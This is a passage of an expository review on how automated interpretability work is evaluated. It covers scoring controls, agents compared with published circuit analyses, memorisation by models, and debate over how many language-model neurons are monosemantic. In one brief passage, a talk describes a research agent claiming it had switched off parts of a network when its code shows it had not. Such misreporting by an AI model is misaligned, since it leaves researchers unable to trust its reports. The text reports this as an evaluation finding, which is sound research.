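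Each pattern would have supported a sensible description, but none held across all three sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. They attribute this partly to the narrow range of English in each collection, which means that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can be very different from one collection to another.

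They also ran a control with random directions in the network's activations, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents a concept.

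### Controls for a credible score

These audits support four controls, each of which tests for a different reason why a score might be misleading.

| Control | What the tester does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-free rules | Answers the same items using only positions, marks and order | A rule does as well as the scorer |
| Shuffled descriptions | Gives the scorer a description of a different unit | The score barely falls |
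| Random networks | Repeats the whole procedure on a network with random weights | The random network scores as well as the trained one |
| Fresh text | Tests the description on new passages from several sources | The score falls sharply |

Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule next to every score. By this standard, a score is evidence about a description only if the scorer beats the rule and shuffling the descriptions brings the scorer down to the rule's level or below. The tester should choose the rules in advance, because someone who tries enough of them could find one that wins by luck.

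Shuffling is a fairly easy test to pass because most shuffled descriptions are about unrelated subjects. A drop in the score shows that the scorer uses the description, but not that the description is precise. Checking precision still requires near misses among the test passages.

Scorers trained on the test data need a stricter control. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's cropped passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, 83% as much, so it could get most of the score from the passages alone. On natural passages, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193.

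The result of comparing a trained model with a random network depends on how the random weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues used random weights matched in size to the trained model's weights. These gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did. If the random network scores well because of single-word features, a tester can compare the scores of features that respond to a wider range of words.

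Fresh text should come from more than one source, and the tester should repeat the test with several draws of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the top features from different draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. New activations also need to be recorded carefully. Chen's had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the marker that normally opens a text was included, but only 0.08 when it was left out. New recordings also can't have been memorised by a scorer, whereas Jev may have seen OpenAI's 2023 data in training.

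## Comparing agents with published human analyses

Most prediction and intervention tests score one unit at a time. A tester can check whether an interpretability agent can work out how several units divide a task by giving it units that researchers have already studied and comparing its conclusions with theirs. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published analyses. Their agent at first seemed competitive with the human researchers, but after examining the results more closely, they warned that such comparisons can be systematically misleading.

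### A circuit that researchers have explained

The best-known of the six analyses concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that produce this answer. These heads form the circuit for the task and fall into groups with different roles.

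Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went". At the second "John", induction heads use this information to detect that the name has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition more directly, by attending to the first "John". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name movers have the opposite effect on the output and make the model less confident, which perhaps reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

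### The six tasks and the agent

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | "John gave a drink to" → "Mary" |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | The same kind of sentence |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" → "O" |
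| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | The colour of a pencil mentioned earlier → "blue" |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | "Box F contains the" → "apple" |

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It receives 20 prompts from the task and studies one component at a time with three main tools. The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token, which shows which words the component promotes. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measures how the studied model's answer changes. Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.

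In one transcript, the agent studied one of GPT-2's name mover heads. The first results showed that 81% of the head's attention went to "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory was the giver. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including that the head finds whoever is not acting and that it attends to names near the start of the sentence. To tell them apart, the agent swapped the order of the names, replaced giving with talking and listening, and added a third person. It eventually described the head as promoting the person who has not acted.

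Across all tasks, the agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component and made 6,382 calls in total. Claude then sorted the components into clusters, using only the descriptions and supporting evidence from this stage.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-pass baseline. The baseline also used Claude Opus 4.1, but it received a fixed set of results from the same tools on 10 prompts and described each component without running its own experiments.

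### Scoring agreement with the researchers

GPT-5, acting as the judge, read each component's description and picked the published group that the description fitted best. The first score is the share of components that the judge matched to the right group.

The second score applies the same test to the descriptions of whole clusters. The judge picks a published group for each cluster, and $r_j$ is the share of the components in cluster $j$ that really belong to that group. With $m$ clusters, the score is the average

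$$\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m}{m} .$$

Each cluster counts equally, whatever its size. If the judge's choice was right for six of the nine heads in one cluster and for the only head in another, the score would be (0.67 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.83, even though the judge chose correctly for only seven of the ten heads.

A program computes the third score without a judge. It pairs the system's clusters with the published groups to maximize agreement, then calculates the share of components that fall in matching groups. This tests whether the system grouped the right components together, regardless of how it described them.

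Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task and the clustering five times for each analysis. The agent and the one-pass baseline both achieved fairly high agreement with the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the baseline, even though it ran thousands more experiments.

High agreement is easier to reach on some tasks than on others. A judge that picked at random would be right half the time on greater-than, but only one time in seven on the Pythia circuit. Greater-than is also easier because its two groups are the attention heads and the MLPs, and the agent knows which kind of component it is studying. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a judge that always chose that group would be right 63% of the time.

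The set-up also raises the clustering scores somewhat, because Claude clusters the components separately for each token position and published groups usually act at a single position. In the "Mary and John" sentence, for example, the previous-token heads act at "went" and the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", so Claude could not put the two groups in the same cluster even if its descriptions of them were useless.

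The agent and the baseline may have tied partly because both saw standard attention and logit-lens results from the start. If those results are enough to choose among two to seven broad roles, further experiments can't raise the score much.

### When the published analysis may be wrong

An agent's explanation may differ from a published label because the label is inaccurate. One of these six analyses gave the "previous-token" label to the Pythia-160M head that fitted it in only 42% of passages. Haklay and colleagues checked the head because the agent's experiments had not consistently shown the expected pattern.

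Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in entity tracking. The published analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One head did so in 90% of them. Another did so in only 17%, and in 66% the logit lens showed it promoting an object from the wrong box above every other word.

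The label may still be right for the group as a whole. Each prompt mentions several objects and many other words, so a head that picks the correct object a third of the time may still beat chance, and 40 such heads could together identify the object. When Haklay and colleagues replaced a head's activation with one from another prompt, the correct answer became noticeably more likely in at most 18% of cases, so even the heads that fitted the label worst rarely made the correct answer less likely. However, the label describes many individual heads poorly, and under this test, an agent's more accurate descriptions of those heads would count as wrong.

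The opposite error is also possible, where an agent gets credit for a description that contains false claims. In the name mover example, the agent added that the head works only for people and fails for companies and celestial bodies, which is not in the published description. The judge could match the agent's description to the right group whether or not the extra claim was true.

The score also doesn't depend on how a system reached its answer, so the agent and the baseline get the same score if they produce the same description. To test whether the name mover head depends on grammar or on the meaning of giving, for example, the agent wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. Haklay and colleagues see such tests as a key advantage over the baseline, which can't check or refine its first hypothesis.

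### Answers from memory

Claude may also have read the published analyses during training. Haklay and colleagues asked it what it knew about indirect object identification, without giving it any experimental results or web access. For five of the six groups of heads in GPT-2 small, Claude named all 16 heads by layer and number and gave their roles correctly. Its only errors in those groups were two extra heads that it listed as duplicate-token heads.

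Claude showed little sign of this knowledge during the main test. It never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terms, although one from the baseline called a head a "name mover". Its answers also contained errors. Haklay and colleagues could easily have missed that Claude knew the circuit if they had not asked it directly.

GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. It correctly named two of the name movers but confused some of the other groups. The agent's summary for the name mover head begins with the head's layer and number, so unless the researchers removed such details, a judge that had memorized the circuit could match the summary from those details alone.

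In other cases, Claude could guess the answer without having memorised it. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said every time that it did not recognise the circuit, but it often gave an outline similar to the published one, in which some heads link objects to boxes, others find the box in the question, and late heads copy the object to the output. One answer put the late heads in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. That error would not lower its score in the main test, where the agent is told which heads to study and only has to describe their roles.

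Checking whether agents can identify the source paper is a common test for memorisation, but it would miss this kind of guessing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a test based on 54 papers, reports that agents rarely identified the papers from anonymised materials, and treats this as evidence that memory did not drive the results. That inference is reasonable when an agent must reproduce a specific result from data and code, but weaker when it only has to describe a plausible role, which it may be able to guess from the task.

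### Adding noise to the experiments

To see whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received on indirect object identification. They shuffled the numbers from each tool and mixed them with the real ones:

$$\text{result} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{original} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the results are real, and at $\alpha=1$ they are entirely shuffled. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. If Claude were only reciting what it remembered, its score should have stayed about the same at every noise level, so the drop is good evidence that both systems relied heavily on the experiments.

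Their scores barely fell at lower noise levels, but this doesn't show that Claude was using its memory there. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the recipient's name. At $\alpha=0.7$, that name would still have a weight of about 0.24, while the shuffled copy would put about 0.56 on a random word, so on a single prompt the random word would look more important. But if the shuffling differed from prompt to prompt, the false peak would move while the smaller one stayed on the recipient, and a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing prompts.

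The experiment also can't rule out that memory helped when the results were real. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on the experiments, so Claude might drop a remembered answer when shuffled results contradict it, but still benefit from that memory when real results agree with it. A more direct control would be to give Claude no experimental results, instead of misleading ones, and compare the scores of its descriptions with those of its usual ones. The noise experiment also covered only one circuit, so it didn't test for guessing on the others.

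Khan and colleagues mostly used networks with built-in answers. In their test on a real model, they also guarded against agents recalling the published analysis by choosing a circuit published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models behind the agents.

### Swapping heads to test the clusters

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's output. The key and query weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, can be exchanged separately from the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it copies from there.

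To measure the effect of a swap, they compare the model's next-token probabilities before it ($P$) and after it ($Q$) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, then

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

which is 0 when the swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads combines the effects of the two swaps:

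$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

They calculated this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the task. They then scored each clustering by its silhouette, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

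$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

A head at an average distance of 0.10 from its own cluster and 0.25 from the nearest other one would score (0.25 − 0.10)/0.25 = 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score for a clustering is the average over all its heads.

The table gives the average for each system, with its best clustering in brackets.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-pass baseline |
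|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The measure covers only attention heads. Greater-than is probably missing because all its heads belong to one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

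The published groups scored well above random ones on all five tasks, even though the swaps don't use the published labels. This suggests that the researchers found real structure and that the measure can detect some of it. The two systems also beat random clusters, but part of that lead may come from clustering each token position separately. Neither system was clearly better overall. The systems' best clusterings for acronyms scored higher than the published one, but that circuit has only eight heads and each system had 15 attempts, so luck could easily explain the difference.

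On four of the five tasks, clusterings with higher silhouettes tended to agree more with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks, but only 0.03 for the Pythia-160M task. A researcher with several runs could use the silhouette to choose a promising clustering without knowing the right answer, though this would not have helped on the Pythia task.

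The measure could also make two heads that do different jobs seem similar if neither has much effect on the prompts used, because swapping them would change little. The silhouette depends only on which heads are grouped together, so a good cluster scores the same whether its description is right or wrong. The measure also doesn't guard against memorisation, since an agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 small would score 0.21, far above the real agent's average of 0.03. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

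### Checking the research as well as the answer

For 17 components, Khan and colleagues had people rate, from 0 to 2, whether each experiment an agent proposed would really test its hypothesis. Scores averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, the agent thought that a component combined information from earlier tokens, when it actually checked each token separately for spam keywords. The planned experiment would have shown whether the component mattered for detecting spam, but not whether it combined information from earlier tokens.

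*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that automates this kind of review and examines a study's code and data as well as its written account. Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

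In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, who helped develop the system, explains that it checks whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. He describes an agent claiming to have switched off parts of a network when its code shows it had not. Comparing only final answers would miss this failure if the agent's conclusion matched the published one. Tan also warns that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents.

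Agents do not always improve descriptions of single SAE features, despite the gains that *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined automatic descriptions of 50 features from Gemma 2 and found clear faults in 38% of them. To correct such faults, the researchers built an agent that could test hypotheses and amplify features. Its descriptions scored about the same as those from EleutherAI's Delphi software, which writes descriptions without running experiments.

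In the LessWrong study, human experts who used Neuronpedia's full set of tools scored lower than both Delphi and the agent. The experts may have written worse descriptions, or the score may not measure what makes an expert's description useful. In the second case, a tie between Delphi and the agent would be only weak evidence that the agent's experiments added nothing.

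## Large surveys of neurons in language models

Estimates of how many neurons in a language model have a short, accurate description vary widely. In 2023, Bills and colleagues found an adequate description for at most 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, one of those researchers, Nick Cammarata, judged that about 70% of a random sample of the same neurons had one main meaning. He gave a figure of about 90% for a newer model. GPT-2 XL had not changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the explainers, the tools and the definition of success.

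### The 2023 survey of GPT-2 XL

About 1,700 of GPT-4's descriptions, or 0.55%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure corresponds to about 5,200 neurons and, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, comes from the project's most generous measure. That measure must be looser than the 0.8 threshold, since it covers three times as many neurons.

A neuron may score low because no short description fits it, because GPT-4 failed to find one that does, or because the simulator made poor use of a good description. Later results suggest that GPT-4's limitations were part of the problem. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons scored far higher than GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. The models and test passages also differed, however, so the gap doesn't measure how much better their explainer was.

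A neuron can even fail the simulation test when its description names the right concept. Suppose a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, and only the first time a passage mentions the ship. In a passage of 20 tokens with four mentions, its activation is 10 on the first mention and 0 on everything else. Given the description "the *Titanic*", a simulator might predict 10 on all four mentions. The score for this passage would be

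$$r = \frac{80}{\sqrt{95}\,\sqrt{320}} \approx 0.46 .$$

This neuron's description scores far below the 0.8 threshold, even though most people would say the neuron has one clear job. Huang and colleagues' audit showed that a description can pass the threshold without being good.

Besides simulation, the neuron ratings in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* were another reason for pessimism in 2023. Cammarata recalls that the paper, which studied a small one-layer language model, rated neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

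### The same network, judged again

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at Goodfire, argues in an essay that most neurons in modern language models can be understood without an SAE to separate their meanings. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the help of modern AI tools. He judged that about 350 of them, or 70%, had one main meaning. At the 2023 rate, only eight or nine neurons in such a sample would have counted as interpretable. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

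The scores in Bills and colleagues' survey depended on predicting how strongly a neuron fires on each token, whereas Cammarata asked whether the things a neuron responds to amount to one main meaning. The *Titanic* neuron would pass Cammarata's test but fail the one Bills and colleagues used. Better explainers probably contributed as well, but it is unclear how much, because no one appears to have published simulation scores for new descriptions of the 500 neurons.

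Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in models like Qwen can produce both large negative and large positive values, and the two ends push the model's output in opposite directions, so it makes sense to describe them separately. But the share of poles with one job can overstate the share of neurons with one job. A neuron that responded to ships at its positive end and to cooking at its negative end would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles had one job and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single job at each end, and many of those would still have two different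 jobs. GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, so this distinction hardly affects the 70% figure.

| Survey | Model and sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | 0.55% |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | The project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
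| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

These figures do not form a trend. The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model but use different criteria and tools. The 90% figure comes from a different model and is a share of poles instead of neurons. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is a solid contribution but overstated in places, also warns in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

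### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on where he sets several thresholds, including how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the same period. Counting the weak activations gives each neuron a cluster of related functions instead of a single narrow one.

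The definition of a "strong" activation also affects how many subjects a neuron appears to respond to. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10 and its 97th percentile is 1. A researcher who examines everything above the 97th percentile will include activations of 2, but one who examines everything above half the maximum will not. If the activations around 2 occur on a second subject, only the first researcher will see it. Cammarata says percentiles are more common today, but he is somewhat against applying any one standard to every neuron.

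The hardest judgement is how closely related two meanings must be to count as one. Cammarata argues that most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to things related to what it originally detected. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the last phrase does not contain "iy".

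Whether this neuron has a single function depends on what the description is for. The chain helps explain why the meanings share a neuron, but predicting when the neuron fires requires a description that lists the links, because no reader could get from "iy" to "do it yourself" unaided. Counting any chain of linked meanings as a single function could also make the claim that a neuron has one function hard to refute, since a long enough chain can connect almost any two things.

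According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata writes in the essay that little depends on the exact number, which he included because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the smaller sets of neurons he examined more closely, he found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He cares more about whether the meanings that share a neuron are related.

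### Related meanings or arbitrary mixtures

Whether a neuron's meanings are related affects how researchers should study networks. One explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because those concepts rarely occur together. If that is right, the combination of meanings in a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers need something like an SAE to separate them. If the meanings instead develop from one another, researchers can study the neurons directly.

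Cammarata's best evidence comes from image networks. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the network that he, Olah and others studied in *Zoom In*. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The description "cats and cars" would predict none of this, so "V shape" is better even by the ordinary standard of predicting responses to other inputs.

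Cammarata also questions the circuit that first led the *Zoom In* team to propose superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with this pattern.

The retraining experiments are more informative because they test a cause. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same model size and training data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He judged that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original ones were hard to interpret.

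Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, not the larger number of unrelated things expected under the superposition account. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

These experiments are good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about language models, which must represent far more concepts than an image classifier. The label "easy to interpret" is also still one researcher's judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns as readily for random directions as for neurons, so an interpretation that fits a neuron's exemplars also needs to predict something beyond them.

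Some of Cammarata's language-model examples meet that standard better than others. One neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of Base64, a code that represents text as seemingly random characters. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. Anyone can check this, but an explainer given only the encoded text would have called the neuron polysemantic. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

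At least one study of small language models does not fit the idea that neurons simply become broader when there are fewer of them. Descriptions of neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' small dense models scored not far above chance on detection. A neuron with a broad but coherent concept should be fairly easy to detect. But the explainer ran no experiments, so it may have missed concepts that a stronger agent would find. Running a modern agent on the same models would help settle this.

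### Testing the new descriptions

Tigges, Cammarata and three colleagues published a companion paper on 10 November 2026 that replaces some of the essay's judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts network, which divides many of its neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token. Cammarata's audit used a different model, so the paper doesn't directly check the 90% figure.

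Tigges and colleagues name three findings that would have counted against studying neurons. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. They might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

The first test measured how much of the neurons' activity matters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on the remaining 7.8%. This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, although an average loss can hide larger damage on rare or difficult text.

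Independent work by Arora and colleagues supports this part of the argument. They found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing the circuits behind a model's behaviour. The finding concerns how many units a circuit needs and doesn't show that a language model can describe each one correctly.

To examine a neuron's role, Tigges and colleagues traced, across different contexts, which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. A neuron that fires on texts about different subjects can have a single mode if it plays the same role in all of them. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

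This is a better basis for counting a neuron's functions than whether a set of texts looks coherent, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. It also measures something different, so a neuron with a rare second mode can fall into the majority category if its first mode has nearly all the effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the number of concepts in a neuron depends partly on what one counts as a concept. They also used random directions as a baseline for this part of the analysis, which addresses the weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed.

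The descriptions themselves come from research agents that run experiments on each neuron. A separate judge model then received only the description. Three of the results are:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection: predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation: predict strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from switching off the neuron |
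| Input synthesis: write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The detection result is much higher than Korznikov and colleagues' scores for dense models. However, testing against random text seldom reveals that a description is too broad. Ordinary text also contains far more passages that leave a neuron silent than passages that activate it. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and a neuron fires strongly in 20 of 1,000 ordinary passages. The judge would accept 19 of those 20 but also 49 of the 980 silent ones, so only 28% of the passages it accepted would activate the neuron.

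The synthesis result is also impressive because the judge had to produce a new input from the description rather than recognise an existing one. It shows that the description includes at least one thing that activates the neuron very strongly. It is less informative about what else activates the neuron, as with the underwater scene that misled MAIA.

The simulation result applies only where the neuron fires strongly. More generally, Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. These ranges contain about 6% of a neuron's activations, far more than the few top exemplars in older work. The top 3% of a million activations is 30,000, whereas GPT-4 saw five excerpts for each GPT-2 neuron.

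The restriction is defensible because stronger activations have more effect on the model and are easier to describe. But it also means that the results don't show that the neurons are fully understood. The 2023 survey also favored strong activations in its choice of excerpts, but its scores included every token in those excerpts. Applying the new range to the old neurons could raise their scores even if the descriptions stayed the same.

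### From single neurons to whole models

Several critics accept that individual neurons may be more readable than researchers had thought, but doubt that this solves the larger problem. Nanda called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Both commented before the companion paper appeared. The paper's measurements address the objection that the claim was only a hunch better than the objection about the underlying problems.

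Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted there, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two figures are percentages of different things. A person could know the main function of nine in ten neurons and still not know how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. Hilton's figure comes closer to measuring what someone would need to know to predict a model's behaviour.

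Explaining a high proportion of single neurons may not be enough to explain even a simple circuit. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. If a tenth of the neurons in such a circuit had a second function or no known function, an explanation that assigned one function to each neuron would be incomplete for about ten of them. The number would be lower if the neurons in important circuits were easier to understand than average.

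Cammarata expects the errors to become easier to find as researchers understand more neurons. He compares the work to a crossword, where each answer limits the possibilities for its neighbours. If an agent labels a neuron as a ship detector, the neurons that feed into it and those it feeds into should be consistent with that label. He also thinks larger models are easier to understand in one respect, because their neurons have narrower functions. On this view, mapping a whole network could be easier than searching for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts.

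This argument is plausible, but in its most ambitious form such work would be most of what interpretability needs, which Cammarata himself calls highly speculative. Neighbouring descriptions can also share a mistake, particularly if the same language model wrote them all, and a trained network, unlike a crossword, has no fixed solution to check them against.

It is also unclear how well the method works on the largest models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3, but the companion paper's main measurements come from a model with 35 billion parameters.

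### Replication and commercial interests

No independent group appears to have repeated Cammarata's audits or Tigges and colleagues' description tests. Independent replication matters more than usual here because the audits rest on judgements about what counts as one job, and because Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, benefits if customers believe that researchers can read neural networks directly.

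Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI later explored buying it for more than $5 billion (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*), and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*).

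The companies did not agree on a sale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. In November, OpenAI instead agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it discovers.

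Anthropic also has a financial link to Goodfire, in which it invested $1 million in 2025. Shone and Dunlap's study, which also favours describing neurons directly, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Supporting evidence from Anthropic is therefore not completely independent, although the investment is small and neither link is evidence that any of the results are wrong.

GPT-2 XL would be the easiest model to start a replication with, because OpenAI has published its 2023 descriptions and scores. Another group could have several people independently judge the same 500 neurons and 500 random directions. It could also run the 2023 simulation test on new descriptions of those neurons, with the same simulator and excerpts. The human judgments would show how much of the 70% depends on who is judging and how readily they see a pattern. The simulation test would show how far better explainers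 alone can raise the 1.7%.
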